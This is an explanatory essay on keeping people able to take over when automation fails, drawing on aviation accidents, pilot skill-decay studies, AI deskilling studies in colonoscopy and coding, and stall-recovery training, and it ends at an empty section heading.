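# Training People to Take Over When Automation Fails

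## What must people be able to do when automation fails?

Automation seldom takes over all of a job. An autopilot flies most of an airline flight, and control systems run chemical plants and power stations through long stretches of normal operation. People monitor these systems and have to step in when they break or meet conditions that their designers did not plan for. To do that, people must be able to notice that automation has failed, find out what is wrong and do the work without it. This ability may be called takeover competence. Airlines and plant operators have tried several kinds of training to maintain it. AI companies now face a similar problem, since AI systems do a growing share of their research and the staff who supervise it do less of it themselves.

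### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is the classic statement of the problem. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about plants where operators run a continuous industrial process from a control room. She argued that designers of such plants tend to see the human operator as unreliable and automate whatever they can. This leaves operators with the tasks that designers could not work out how to automate, including the hardest ones, and takes away the easy work that used to keep them in practice.

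People must be able to take manual control. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly in a few actions, while a beginner overshoots and the output swings around the target. Manual skills decay without use, especially the sense of how much input to give and when, so an expert who has spent years watching the automation may perform like a beginner when taking over. If the process then behaves oddly, the operator cannot easily tell whether the plant is faulty or their own last input was clumsy. Something has usually already gone wrong by the time they take over, so they need more skill than normal operation requires.

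Automation also weakens operators' ability to diagnose faults. People retrieve knowledge more easily the more often they use it, and Bainbridge argued that operators learn how a process behaves only by using that knowledge and seeing the results, so they retain little classroom theory taught without exercises. Operators also need to know what the plant is doing right now. Those in manual plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who takes over from automation in a hurry has no time to do this. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, which later operators would not have.

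Even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when they monitor a system in which very little happens. They therefore need alarms to alert them to problems, and somebody has to notice when the alarms fail.

Some failures are better handled automatically than by people trained to take over. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown for plants that are simple and cheap to shut down, and she thought only a reliable automatic response would do for failures that develop within seconds. Training matters most when a process can't simply be stopped, as with an aircraft in the air, and people have some time to act. Her last irony was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human, may need the greatest investment in training. Her paper bases its argument on other people's studies, and only measurement can establish how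 fast each skill fades.

### Skill, rule and knowledge

In the same year Jens Rasmussen, of the Risø National Laboratory in Denmark, published a distinction between three levels of behaviour that helps to specify what the person taking over has to do. Skill-based behaviour is practised action without deliberate thought, like riding a bicycle. Rule-based behaviour applies a known rule to a recognised situation; the rule may come from experience, a colleague or a written procedure. Knowledge-based behaviour starts where no rule fits. The person has to make the goal explicit, use an understanding of how the system works to predict what each possible action would do, and choose one. In practice the levels overlap, and people move between them.

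Pilots need all three when an aircraft's airspeed sensors fail. Airliners measure speed with Pitot probes, small tubes that face into the airflow and sense its pressure. If ice crystals clog them, the displayed speeds drop sharply or disagree, and the autopilot disconnects.

- **Skill-based:** the pilot holds the nose and wings steady by hand, with small inputs.
- **Rule-based:** the pilot recognises the pattern as "unreliable airspeed" and applies the procedure for it. On an Airbus A330 in cruise that meant switching off the flight director (the display that tells the pilot which control inputs to make), disconnecting the automatic thrust, and setting a nose-up angle of about 5 degrees with a matching thrust.
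- **Knowledge-based:** the pilot reasons that an aircraft in steady flight cannot have lost 200 knots in a moment, so the reading must be wrong. Raising the nose would trade real speed for height, and at cruising altitude there is little speed to spare before the wing stalls, that is, meets the air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift.

Blocked probes are an anticipated failure because designers or trainers foresaw them and wrote a procedure or exercise for them. An unanticipated failure is one, or a combination of several, for which no procedure or exercise exists. People can move from the first kind to the second without realising it. Rasmussen quoted the testimony to Congress of operators from Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant where a reactor partly melted down in 1979. One said that the gauges worked for the accidents the designers had thought of, but that in other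 accidents they could "lead you to make wrong inferences". He had taken a high water level to mean there was too much water in the system, as the emergency procedure had taught him, when the reactor was in fact losing water. A colleague described the crew going through several procedures in search of the right one, which nobody had written.

### Air France 447

On the night of 31 May 2009, an Air France A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris with 228 people on board. The *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French accident investigation agency BEA, reconstructs the flight using recorders that search teams raised from the Atlantic two years after the crash.

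The captain was resting and two copilots were in the cockpit when ice crystals probably blocked the airspeed probes at 35,000 feet. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls changed from "normal law", in which computers prevent a stall whatever the pilot does with the stick, to "alternate law", which lacks that protection. The copilot who took the controls moved the stick from side to side, nearly to its stops, and within ten seconds had pulled the nose up to 11 degrees. His colleague called out that they had lost the speed readings, then read out system messages in a disorganised way. Neither connected the loss of the readings with the procedure for it. The left-hand display was wrong for only 29 seconds, but by the time it recovered, the aircraft was climbing and had actually lost about 50 knots.

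A stall warning then sounded for 54 seconds while the pilot flying kept making nose-up inputs. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, when the aircraft was falling at 10,000 feet a minute. By then the warning had stopped because the computers were rejecting the extreme readings as invalid. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. Anyone relying on the warning alone would have concluded that lowering the nose was a mistake, and knowing otherwise required some idea of how the warning worked. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected.

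All three pilots had practised unreliable airspeed in a simulator, the copilot at the controls only four months before the accident. The exercise took place in the climb just after take-off, in normal law, with no alarms, whereas the real failure came in cruise, in alternate law, amid several alarms. Air France and Airbus reasonably argued that nobody can rehearse a procedure in every phase of flight and that the most critical cases are those near the ground. According to AIN's *Air France 447 Probe Raises Questions about Stall Warning Ergonomics* (2012), a trade-press account of the investigators' analysis, the pilots had also met very few stalls in training, and a simple nose-down input soon after the buffeting began would have recovered the aircraft.

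Steady handling in the first half-minute, and then recognising the stall, seem to have mattered more than knowing the airspeed procedure better. The BEA examined 13 other airspeed failures in cruise on A330s and the similar A340. It found no sign that any of the crews had applied the procedure, and four of them had not identified the problem as unreliable airspeed. Yet every aircraft stayed within its flight envelope, the range of speeds, heights and angles in which it can fly safely. The pilots mostly held a cruise attitude or descended a little. In a simulation of the accident flight with no pilot input, the aircraft rolled gradually, but its pitch and height changed little. The 13 cases are only those for which the investigators could get enough data, and the airspeed losses in them were fairly short.

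### Qantas 32

Seventeen months later, on 4 November 2010, an Airbus A380 with 469 people on board had just left Singapore for Sydney when a turbine disc in one of its four engines burst. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight uncontained engine failure* (2013) reports that fragments damaged about 650 wires, and that the aircraft lost some or all of the function of its hydraulics, electrics, brakes, flight controls and fuel system. The damage was greater than predicted by the model that regulators had given manufacturers for such bursts.

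No procedure covered that combination, but each alert had its own. The A380's monitoring system ranks faults by urgency and displays the steps for each in turn. The crew took about 50 minutes to work through the procedures, and much of that was ordinary rule-based work.

The pilots had to think harder where the instructions looked doubtful or ran out. All the damage was on the left, so when they saw an alert for a hydraulic system powered by the two right-hand engines, they wondered whether the monitoring system was at fault and checked the engine and hydraulic displays. They decided to keep acting on the alerts, all of which Airbus later judged valid. They decided against any further fuel transfer because they could not be sure that the fuel system was intact. When they entered nine failed systems into the program that calculates landing distance, it returned no result. They tried again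 with the aircraft's actual weight, and the program calculated that they could land with 100 metres of runway to spare. The captain also disconnected the autopilot to test how the aircraft handled, and the crew repeated the checks each time they changed its configuration for landing. The aircraft stopped about 150 metres from the end of the runway, and the investigators recorded no injuries on board.

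### Why two flights cannot show what training does

The crews faced very different tasks, so comparing them doesn't show that one understood its aircraft and the other had only learned drills.

| | Air France 447 | Qantas 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Time from first failure to end of flight | under 4½ minutes | about 1¾ hours |
| Autopilot | disconnected at once | usable until about 800 feet on the approach |
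| Pilots present at the failure | 2, with about 9,500 flying hours between them | 5, with about 72,000 |
| Conditions | night, cloud, turbulence | daylight, good visibility |

Any of these could explain much of the difference in outcome. The ATSB thought the captain and first officer would probably have responded similarly without the three extra pilots, though perhaps more slowly, but that is a judgement about a hypothetical flight. Nobody gave comparable crews different training and then put them through the same failure. These two flights are also famous because of their outcomes, so the 13 lesser-known airspeed failures are a better guide to what usually happens. Even those provide little evidence about training, because the crews flew for five airlines and nobody assigned them to different programmes for comparison.

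### Four kinds of training, and a test

Organisations that depend on automation use four main kinds of training to keep people able to take over. Upset-recovery and surprise training puts pilots into simulated upsets (aircraft states outside normal flight, such as a stall or an extreme bank angle), sometimes without telling them what is coming. Required manual practice has people periodically do by hand the work that automation normally does. In fault-finding exercises, trainees look for a fault that an instructor has put into a simulator or a real system. Unannounced drills stage a failure during ordinary work without warning the people on duty.

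Two separate properties decide how much such training is worth. Transfer is how far it improves performance in situations that differ from the ones practised, and retention is how much of the skill remains after a period without practice. A convincing study would therefore show that the training helps:

1. with a fault the trainees have not practised,
2. given without warning,
3. after a delay,
4. compared with a group trained another way.

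The Air France exercise illustrates why each condition matters. A crew that sets the right pitch and thrust just after take-off has learned that drill, but may not manage in cruise. A crew that has just read a briefing on airspeed faults does not have to notice or identify one, which removes two-thirds of takeover competence from the test, along with the startle of a real failure and the mistaken expectations that can come with it. The pilot flying had practised four months before he needed the skill, and the captain almost fifteen months before, so a test on the afternoon of the training would be weak evidence of what either could still do. A few hours in a simulator probably beat none, whatever the pilots do there, so a comparison group with no simulator time would not help an airline decide how best to use a fixed number of hours.

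Even an experiment that met all four conditions could not test how people handle a truly unknown fault. As Bainbridge pointed out, nobody can simulate one, so instructors have to use faults that are new only to the trainee. She concluded that training should teach general strategies instead of specific responses, and added that it is ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide the intelligence. Experiments can test whether people are able to learn such strategies and apply them to faults they have never seen.

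## Which skills fade when automation does the work?

Bainbridge expected automation to weaken both an operator's hand control and their ability to find faults. Later experiments mostly support her, but the two skills don't seem to fade equally. Airline pilots who have spent most of their careers with an autopilot can usually still steer the aircraft, but they have more trouble keeping track of where they are in a procedure and working out which instrument is wrong. The best evidence for this difference is one small NASA simulator study. Several other studies suggest that hand control fades too when researchers measure it more finely.

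### Four months without practice

Psychologists were measuring how fast people forget flying skills well before computers navigated airliners. Robert Mengelkoch, Jack Adams and Charles Gainer ran the classic experiment, reported it in 1960 and published it in a journal in 1971. Gardlin and Sitterley (1972) describe it in *Degradation of Learned Skills*, a literature review for NASA. The subjects were 26 University of Illinois students, though later papers sometimes call them pilots. After four hours of lessons, they flew the same 50-minute instrument mission in a basic simulator, five times in one group and ten times in the other. About 121 days later, they flew it again.

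Both groups had forgotten a good deal of procedure. Students with ten missions made extra errors equal to 16.5% of all possible errors, and those with five made 20.1%. The loss was largest, at 20.9% and 28.2%, for procedures they did not have to combine with flying the aircraft. Their control of the aircraft declined less. The ten-mission students had become significantly worse only at holding airspeed, while the five-mission students had also become worse at holding altitude and bank angle. Neither group needed more than four missions to regain its earlier standard of control.

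Gardlin and Sitterley rejected the simple division between control and procedural skills, citing experiments that varied how organised a task was. Steering is a well-organised task in which each correction follows from the last, whereas a procedure is often a list of steps with little to connect them. If Gardlin and Sitterley were right, people should remember a procedure longer when they understand why each step follows the one before, but the Illinois experiment did not test that.

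*The Doing* (Gawron, 2019), a review of several decades of such studies, reports a similar pattern in a simulated space launch from 1972. People performed procedures much worse after one month without practice, while their control skills declined only moderately until about three months. There are exceptions in both directions. People who had learned an 83-step industrial painting process showed no significant loss after 70 days, and twelve test pilots became less likely to land a simulated lunar craft the longer they went without practice. The best predictor of how much of a skill people keep seems to be how well they first learned it.

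### Taking the automation away in steps

Airline pilots, by contrast, fly all the time but lack practice at the tasks the automation performs. Many airlines let them practice by occasionally switching the automation off. When it is on, pilots are supposed to follow along, for example by checking the computer's descent point against their own rough calculation.

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested whether this is enough. They put 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a full simulator at NASA's Ames Research Center. The pilots averaged 17,844 flying hours and had spent 73% of those hours in aircraft with a flight management computer, which holds the whole route and navigates along it. A 747 pilot working with the researchers sat in the other seat and carried out routine requests, but did not give advice or point out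 problems.

To test hand control, the researchers had the pilots fly an arrival, an approach and a missed approach (abandoning the landing and climbing away). The pilots did this once by hand while following the flight director, with automatic thrust, and once on raw data, with neither autopilot nor flight director. They also flew the arrival on full automation for comparison. The researchers counted an error when a pilot strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed or 300 feet from the assigned altitude, or drifted far enough off course to push the needle to the end of its scale.

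Only two of the 16 pilots said they even sometimes practised raw-data flying, yet most flew acceptably that way. On the arrival they missed 7 of 48 speed assignments and 5 of 48 altitudes, compared with 4 and 1 on full automation, but the differences were not significant. On the approach they missed 3 of 48 speeds and no altitudes. They had more trouble on the missed approach, where a lot happens quickly, missing 12 of 32 speeds on raw data and 2 of 32 with the flight director. Casner and colleagues described the pilots' hand skills as rusty but largely intact.

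Next the researchers took away the flight management computer and had the pilots navigate the older way, with radio beacons and a chart. All 16 had learned to do this in their early training, and none of them practised it any more. Fifteen tuned the beacon correctly and fifteen managed to fly to it. After that, things went wrong:

- Four pilots missed descents that they had read off the chart and said aloud. The average altitude error was nearly 4,700 feet.
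- Four did not set the course for the final approach.
- Seven misjudged the missed approach point, where a pilot who cannot see the runway must give up the landing.
- Three descended below the minimum altitude.
- Six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the approach.

The pilots still knew how to operate the equipment, but they made errors when they failed to look back at the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next. The computer and its map display normally do this for them. Only one pilot completed the whole exercise without an error of this kind.

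About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the task at hand, the flight more generally or something else. They reported unrelated thoughts 20% of the time with the flight management computer on and 5% of the time without it. Pilots who reported more unrelated thoughts also made more navigation errors (r = .56, so mind-wandering accounted for about 30% of the variation in errors). According to *Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015), a Flight Safety Foundation article, a companion study from the same sessions found that pilots' minds sometimes wandered during the quiet periods that automation was supposed to free for planning ahead.

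Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep the skill only if they follow the flight while the computer navigates. That is plausible, but the correlation would look the same if some people were simply worse at concentrating, with or without automation. The estimate is also imprecise, because with 16 pilots the 95% confidence interval around the correlation of .56 runs from roughly .1 to .8.

### Finding a fault with the warnings disabled

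The same pilots also had to diagnose instrument faults. Without telling them, the researchers disabled the system that alerts the crew to instrument failures, then introduced three faults. In one, the pilot's altimeter lagged behind the true altitude, and in another, the pilot's heading indicator was skewed. Other instruments in the cockpit still showed the correct altitude and heading. In the third, the researchers blocked the system that senses air pressure, so every airspeed display was wrong in the same way.

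| Pilots out of 16 who... | Altimeter | Heading indicator | Airspeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| said that something was wrong | 16 | 15 | 16 |
| checked other instruments | 11 | 10 | 15 |
| diagnosed the fault | 13 | 9 | 15 |
| flew the aircraft into trouble | 12 left their assigned altitude | 6 left their assigned heading | 15 triggered the stall warning |

Nearly all the pilots noticed each fault, so they seem to have kept that skill, at least in a simulator, where they may half expect trouble. Responding correctly was harder. Three-quarters of the pilots followed the faulty altimeter more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude, even though the flight director was guiding them correctly. All five who did not check another altimeter made this error, but so did seven of the eleven who did. For those seven, the check must have come too late or left them unsure which altimeter to believe.

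The airspeed failure resembled the one on Air France 447, but in one respect it was harder to spot because all the displays matched. Fifteen of the 16 pilots followed the false readings until the stick shaker vibrated the controls to warn of an approaching stall. Fourteen then lowered the nose, as they should, but only five added thrust. Half the pilots had no more than two warnings before they resolved the problem, and the other half had between 4 and 13. Since 15 pilots eventually diagnosed the failure, much of the difference between them was probably in how long they took. Pilots whose minds wandered more over the whole session also tended to have more stall warnings (r = .76).

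Seven of the 16 pilots said their airline's regular training at least sometimes included puzzling instrument indications. They did no better than the other nine on any of the three faults. Casner and colleagues think airlines may rehearse only a few familiar failures, as an earlier study by Casner had suggested. But comparing groups this small can reveal only a very large effect, and "at least sometimes" could mean anything from a yearly exercise to a single session years ago. Casner told Inside Science that the pilots were good at noticing problems but weaker at troubleshooting them, and that training does not really teach people how to plan an investigation. In the same article, John Hansman, an aeronautics professor at MIT, called 16 pilots a reasonable number for such an expensive experiment.

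Sixteen pilots are enough to show that these problems are common among similar pilots, but the study provides less evidence about what caused the problems. The researchers did not test the same pilots earlier in their careers or compare them with pilots who still navigated by beacon every day. The evidence that the pilots were once good at these tasks is mostly their own recollection of their training. All 16 remembered considerable practice with beacons, and 13 remembered considerable practice with puzzling indications. They had probably lost some skill, since they must have passed instrument flying tests to get their licences, but the amount is unknown.

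### How well does hand-flying last?

There is some evidence against Casner's finding that hand control survives. For his doctoral thesis at Cranfield University, *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners* (2009), Ebbatson tested 66 pilots from an airline that flew mostly short routes. (He and three colleagues published the main results in 2010.) The pilots flew a Boeing 737 simulator on raw data with one engine shut down, no automatic thrust and a shifting crosswind. The cloud was too low for a landing, so they also had to fly a missed approach. An examiner judged that 78% of them flew to a desirable standard and that the other 22% were tolerable but noticeably weaker.

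Ebbatson compared these flights with the pilots' experience. Performance was significantly related to the number of approaches a pilot had flown by hand in the previous month, which ranged from none to ten and averaged three, but not to total flying hours. After adjusting for total hours, pilots with more recent practice held a steadier airspeed on the approach (r = −.436, or about a fifth of the variation) and moved the controls less. Pilots with long experience in older, less automated aircraft used the controls somewhat more smoothly in parts of the exercise, but did not control speed, height or course any better. Earlier experience apparently does not make up for a lack of recent practice.

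Some of Ebbatson's results may be due to chance. He tested more than 70 relationships between recent practice and some measure of flying, and three or four of them would come out as significant by chance. He found twelve, and the one for airspeed was strong, so chance is unlikely to explain them all. The bigger worry is the direction of cause, because pilots have some choice about when to switch off the autopilot, and those who fly well by hand may do it more often. Ebbatson tested each pilot only once, and he recommended following the same pilots over time as they move from manual to highly automated aircraft, which would be a much better test.

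*Flying the Needles* describes another simulator experiment with a similar result. Four equal groups of pilots (short-haul captains, short-haul first officers, long-haul captains and long-haul first officers) flew instrument approaches. The long-haul pilots were less accurate, and recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience or time since flight school. By Ebbatson's account, a short-haul pilot typically flies four or more flights a day, while a long-haul pilot may fly six or eight a month and handle the controls on only some of them. The two groups may also differ in other ways, since pilots' schedules and careers are not random.

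Gillen (2010) reported in *Diminishing Skills?* that airline pilots' basic instrument flying fell below the standard for an airline transport pilot's certificate. His pilots also rated their skills higher than their flying justified. In Ebbatson's sample, however, 77% thought that flying automated aircraft had made their manual skills worse. Self-assessment may therefore show that pilots are worried, but it's a poor way to measure how far a skill has declined.

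Ebbatson's findings appear to conflict with Casner's largely because the two researchers defined errors differently. Casner's standard did not count an 8-knot variation in speed as an error, but Ebbatson's did. Ebbatson also gave his pilots a harder task, flying with an engine out. Casner's pilots missed more than a third of their assigned speeds in the busiest part of the flight. The safest reading is that experienced pilots keep enough hand-flying skill for a routine approach but lose precision without recent practice, especially when they are busy. Some airlines have responded by requiring or encouraging pilots to fly by hand.

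### Planning a flight with a tablet

None of these studies assigned anyone to use automation. *Cognitive skill degradation* (Volz, 2018), a master's thesis at Iowa State University, did so with a simpler task. Volz first interviewed pilots about flight planning. They named calculation and estimation as the hardest skills for novices, and said that a good pilot makes a rough estimate to notice when the computer's answer is wrong. People who let a computer do all their calculations get little practice at estimating.

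Volz then taught 59 students, none of whom had planned a flight before, to work out headings, times and fuel use with an E6-B, a hand-held calculator that works like a slide rule. Each student had to get a perfect score on a practice test before starting. There were five sessions, two weeks apart, and 46 students finished. One group always used the E6-B, and another alternated between it and a tablet version. The automation group used the E6-B in the first session, the tablet in the next three, and the E6-B again in the last.

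| Average score with the E6-B | First session | Last session |
|---|---|---|
| Always by hand | 73% | 50% |
| Alternating | 75% | 47% |
| Automation in between | 78% | 37% |

The automation group declined most, and significantly more than the students who always worked by hand. At the end, its students also took longer than those who worked by hand (10 minutes compared with 6.8) and found the work much harder. Volz concluded that the results fully supported her hypothesis that automation would cause greater loss.

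That conclusion is stronger than the numbers justify. The three groups' final scores did not differ significantly, and each student answered only six questions per session. One passage of the thesis also gives the automation group's first score as 95%, which appears to be its score from the second session and exaggerates the fall. Most importantly, the students who never touched the tablet also declined, from 73% to 53% in the first two weeks, and then stayed about there. Their decline was about half as large as the automation group's. The researchers deliberately gave no feedback after the sessions, so a student who had misunderstood a step could go on making the same mistake. The experiment shows that working by hand does not by itself maintain a newly learned skill if nobody corrects the errors, and it gives moderate evidence that using the tablet makes things worse.

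### Doctors and programmers who work with AI

Researchers have recently looked for similar effects from AI. The best-known medical study concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor works. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system at the end of 2021. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After the introduction, they did some examinations with AI and some without.

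The researchers compared only unaided examinations, from the three months before the AI was introduced and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795) before and 22.4% (145 of 648) after. The difference of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

The study compared results before and after AI was introduced, but had no group of centres that carried on without it, so it cannot separate the effect of AI from other changes at the same time. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before the introduction to 1,382 after it, including the AI-assisted ones. Tired or hurried doctors might miss more adenomas with or without AI. The patients in the two periods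 may also have differed in ways that age and sex do not capture.

Even if the AI was responsible, three months seems a short time for someone who has done thousands of examinations to forget what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suggested that doctors who get used to the AI's help become less focused and less motivated when they work without it. That would be a change in attention, closer to the mind-wandering of Casner's pilots than to the Illinois students' forgetting, and it might reverse faster. Researchers could check this by retesting the doctors after several weeks without AI, and by introducing the system at different centres on different dates, so that the effects of a general change in workload would also appear at centres that didn't have the system yet.

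Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, published a randomised trial in January 2026 on whether AI help keeps people from learning. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 mostly junior software developers who used Python regularly but did not know Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. All of them had to build two small features with Trio, and a randomly chosen half had an AI assistant that could write the correct solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on the ideas they had just used.

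The developers with AI scored 50% on average, and those without it scored 67%. The gap was widest on questions about debugging (finding out why code does not work). The AI group finished about two minutes faster, but the difference was not significant. Developers without AI ran into more errors and had to resolve them, which Shen and Tamkin think is one reason they learned more.

Some people in the AI group did well. Those who asked the AI to explain things, or asked it only conceptual questions, tended to score 65% or more, while those who handed over the coding or relied on the AI to fix their errors tended to score below 40%. This finding has the most obvious practical use of any in the trial, but the evidence for it is the weakest. Shen and Tamkin did not assign people to these ways of working, only a handful of people used each one, and developers who ask for explanations may have learned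 more anyway.

Random assignment makes the main result more convincing than that of the colonoscopy study, but the trial covers a narrow situation. The developers spent about an hour on an unfamiliar library and took the quiz straight afterwards, so the trial didn't test what either group remembered a month later, or whether the AI group would have caught up with more use. Weaker debugging skills probably matter more than weaker recall of syntax, because an AI can supply the syntax, but the person supervising it has to recognise when its code is wrong. Shen and Tamkin tested an assistant that answered questions in a side panel, and they expected a larger effect from agents that do most of the coding themselves.

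### Losing a skill and never acquiring it

The developers in the coding trial had no knowledge of Trio to lose, and the AI got in the way of learning it. Casner's pilots had learned to navigate by beacon, thoroughly by their own account, and had then stopped doing it. Volz's students were in between, because they had passed a test on the first day but had barely had time to learn the method properly.

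People who have lost a skill usually relearn it faster than they first learned it. Gawron quotes Gardlin and Sitterley's review, which concluded that people typically return to their old standard in fewer than half as many practice attempts as the original training took. She also reports a 1971 study in which commercial pilots whose proficiency had lapsed needed 25 minutes of ground instruction and an hour and a half in the air to regain it. A refresher works for these people because they have learned the skill before. Someone who never learned it needs the full course, and a short refresher might leave them able to recite a procedure but with little idea of when it applies.

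The results from experienced pilots may therefore be too optimistic for their successors. Casner and colleagues said that their recommendations assume pilots master the basic skills first, and that cutting back early training in hand-flying or instrument scanning could invalidate their findings. Bainbridge had the same concern about plant operators. Ebbatson's sample already included senior pilots who had spent almost their whole careers in highly automated aircraft.

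Organisations can find out whether staff have lost a skill or never had it without waiting for a study that follows people for years. They could ask staff who no longer do a task to do it unaided, correct them when they make mistakes, and count how many attempts they need to reach the required standard. Those who have lost the skill should recover it within a few attempts, while those who never had it will improve at about the speed of beginners.

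## Does upset-recovery training hold up when the upset is a surprise?

Many airline pilots have never learned to recover an airliner from a full stall. They stalled light aircraft as students, but until recently their airlines had to train them only up to the warning that comes before a stall. Upset prevention and recovery training (UPRT) goes further, and since 2019 US airline pilots have had to practise recovering from full stalls in a simulator. The recovery is a short procedure that works whatever caused the stall. Pilots follow it fairly well when they know a stall is coming, but when it surprises them, many leave out steps or do them in the wrong order, even a few minutes after practising.

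### Why the nose goes down first

A wing stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the oncoming air, becomes too steep. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) notes in *Stall Spin Training* (2022) that a wing can stall at any speed, in any attitude and at any power setting. An aircraft can stall with its nose below the horizon if it is falling steeply enough.

With input from five aircraft manufacturers, the FAA drew up a standard recovery, which it explains step by step in *Stall Prevention and Recovery Training* (2017):

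1. Disconnect the autopilot and automatic thrust, because they may make changes that the pilot doesn't notice.
2. Push the nose down until the stall warning stops.
3. Roll the wings level, so that the lift points upwards again.
4. Adjust the thrust as needed.
5. Retract the speed brakes (panels on the wing that slow the aircraft).
6. Return gently to the intended flight path, since a hard pull can stall the wing again.

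Pilots push the nose down before rolling or adding thrust because pushing reduces the angle of attack, which ends the stall. The ailerons, which roll the aircraft, work poorly on a stalled wing, so a pilot who tries to level the wings first wastes time. Full thrust can make things worse on an aircraft with engines under its wings, because it swings the nose up when the speed is low.

Pushing the nose towards the ground goes against instinct. Flight instructor Rich Stowell warns that startled pilots have a reflex to pull back on the controls (General Aviation News, 2026). He was writing about spiral dives in small aircraft, but airline instructors see a similar reaction to the stick pusher, a device on some airliners that moves the controls forward when the wing is about to stall. The FAA reports that most instructors find pilots pull against it the first time, regardless of their classroom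 training.

For many pilots it also goes against earlier training. Airlines used to teach them to add full thrust at the stall warning and lose as little height as possible. That can work before the wing stalls, but it teaches pilots to avoid losing height, and recovering from a full stall requires losing it. At cruising altitude, a recovery may take several thousand feet. The FAA has dropped the old standard and says some pilots may have to unlearn it.

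### From Colgan 3407 to full-stall training

On 12 February 2009, a Bombardier turboprop flown by Colgan Air crashed into a house near Buffalo, New York, killing 50 people. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported on the accident in *Loss of Control on Approach* (2010). The crew had let the speed fall on the approach, which set off the stick shaker, a stall warning. It started at a higher speed than usual because the crew had left a switch set for icing conditions. The captain could have lowered the nose and added power, but according to the FAA's *Bombardier DHC-8-400*, he pulled the nose up to 18 degrees, and the aircraft entered a full stall. The stick pusher moved the controls forward three times, and he pulled back each time.

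The NTSB found that the captain's response to the stick shaker "should have been automatic", but that his actions were inconsistent with his training and consistent with "startle and confusion" (*Colgan Findings*, 2022, reprinted by the FAA). So the accident was not simply due to a lack of training on stall warnings, although he had not learned to treat the stick pusher as a proper part of the recovery.

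Congress responded in August 2010 with a law that ordered the FAA to make airlines train all their pilots to recognise, avoid and recover from stalls and other upsets. The FAA issued the rule in *Qualification, Service, and Use of Crewmembers and Aircraft Dispatchers* (2013) and gave airlines until 12 March 2019 to start the full-stall part. The version in force in July 2026, which the US government publishes online in the eCFR, has pilots practise the following in a high-grade simulator every 24 months:

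- slow flight by hand
- flying by hand without reliable airspeed readings, the failure that began the Air France 447 accident
- departures and arrivals by hand on instruments
- recovery from upsets
- recovery from a full stall, and from a stick pusher if the aircraft has one, with an instructor guiding them.

Airlines don't test their pilots on full stalls. The FAA describes the full stall as an instructor-led experience and says examiners should check only the response to the warning before a stall. The FAA encourages some careful use of surprise in training but rules out surprise in checks. A pilot can therefore meet every requirement without ever having recovered from an unannounced full stall.

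Since December 2019, European Union regulators have also required new airline pilots to take an advanced UPRT course, with at least three hours of upset training in a real aeroplane, before they learn to fly their first airliner.

### Simulators that could not stall properly

A simulator calculates how the aircraft responds from an aerodynamic model, which engineers build largely from flight tests. Because airlines only had to train pilots up to the stall warning, most models stopped being reliable not far beyond it. Below the stall, engineers can often extend a model by assuming that a slightly larger angle of attack has a slightly larger effect. According to the FAA, that assumption fails at the stall, where the aircraft's behaviour may become nonlinear or unstable. The controls become sluggish, the aircraft shakes and one wing may drop. No two stalls are quite alike. An airline pilot writing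 in Aviation Week's *The Crosscheck* recalled years of stall exercises in simulators that couldn't reproduce any of this.

The FAA therefore set new standards for simulators in 2016. The Flight Safety Foundation noted that these were difficult to meet because manufacturers had not supplied the necessary data for many types of aircraft. One alternative was to build a plausible stall model without flight-test data. *An Evaluation of Several Stall Models for Commercial Transport Training* (Schroeder, Bürki-Cohen and colleagues, 2014) tested this approach for the FAA. It used three models in a Boeing 737-800 simulator: the simulator's original model, a "representative" model that engineers built from wind-tunnel data, computer calculations and a test pilot's judgement, and a "specific" model based on hundreds of real 737 stalls.

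Schroeder and colleagues divided 45 airline pilots into three groups, and each group practised stalls on a different model until they were proficient. All the pilots then took a test on the specific model. The average pilot reached the highest standard whichever model they had trained on. At low altitude, recovery times differed by 2.8 seconds between pilots trained on the representative model and those trained on the specific one. The researchers concluded that the representative approach was feasible when flight data are unavailable.

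Nine test pilots, eight of whom had stalled a 737 or its military version, were less sure how realistic the simulator was. One rated a model's usefulness in training 1 out of 7, while another gave the same model 6. Most thought the shaking was too weak, even though the engineers had already more than doubled it. One said the real aircraft shakes so hard that you can't read the instruments. Simulators also can't reproduce the forces that press pilots into their seats when they pull up too hard. During one high-altitude recovery, the calculated load swung by more than the aircraft's own weight, which the pilot would have felt at once in flight. These limits matter if the training is to carry over to a real stall, and the tests at the end of the training used only stalls that the pilots knew were coming.

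### Forty-five pilots meet a stall they did not expect

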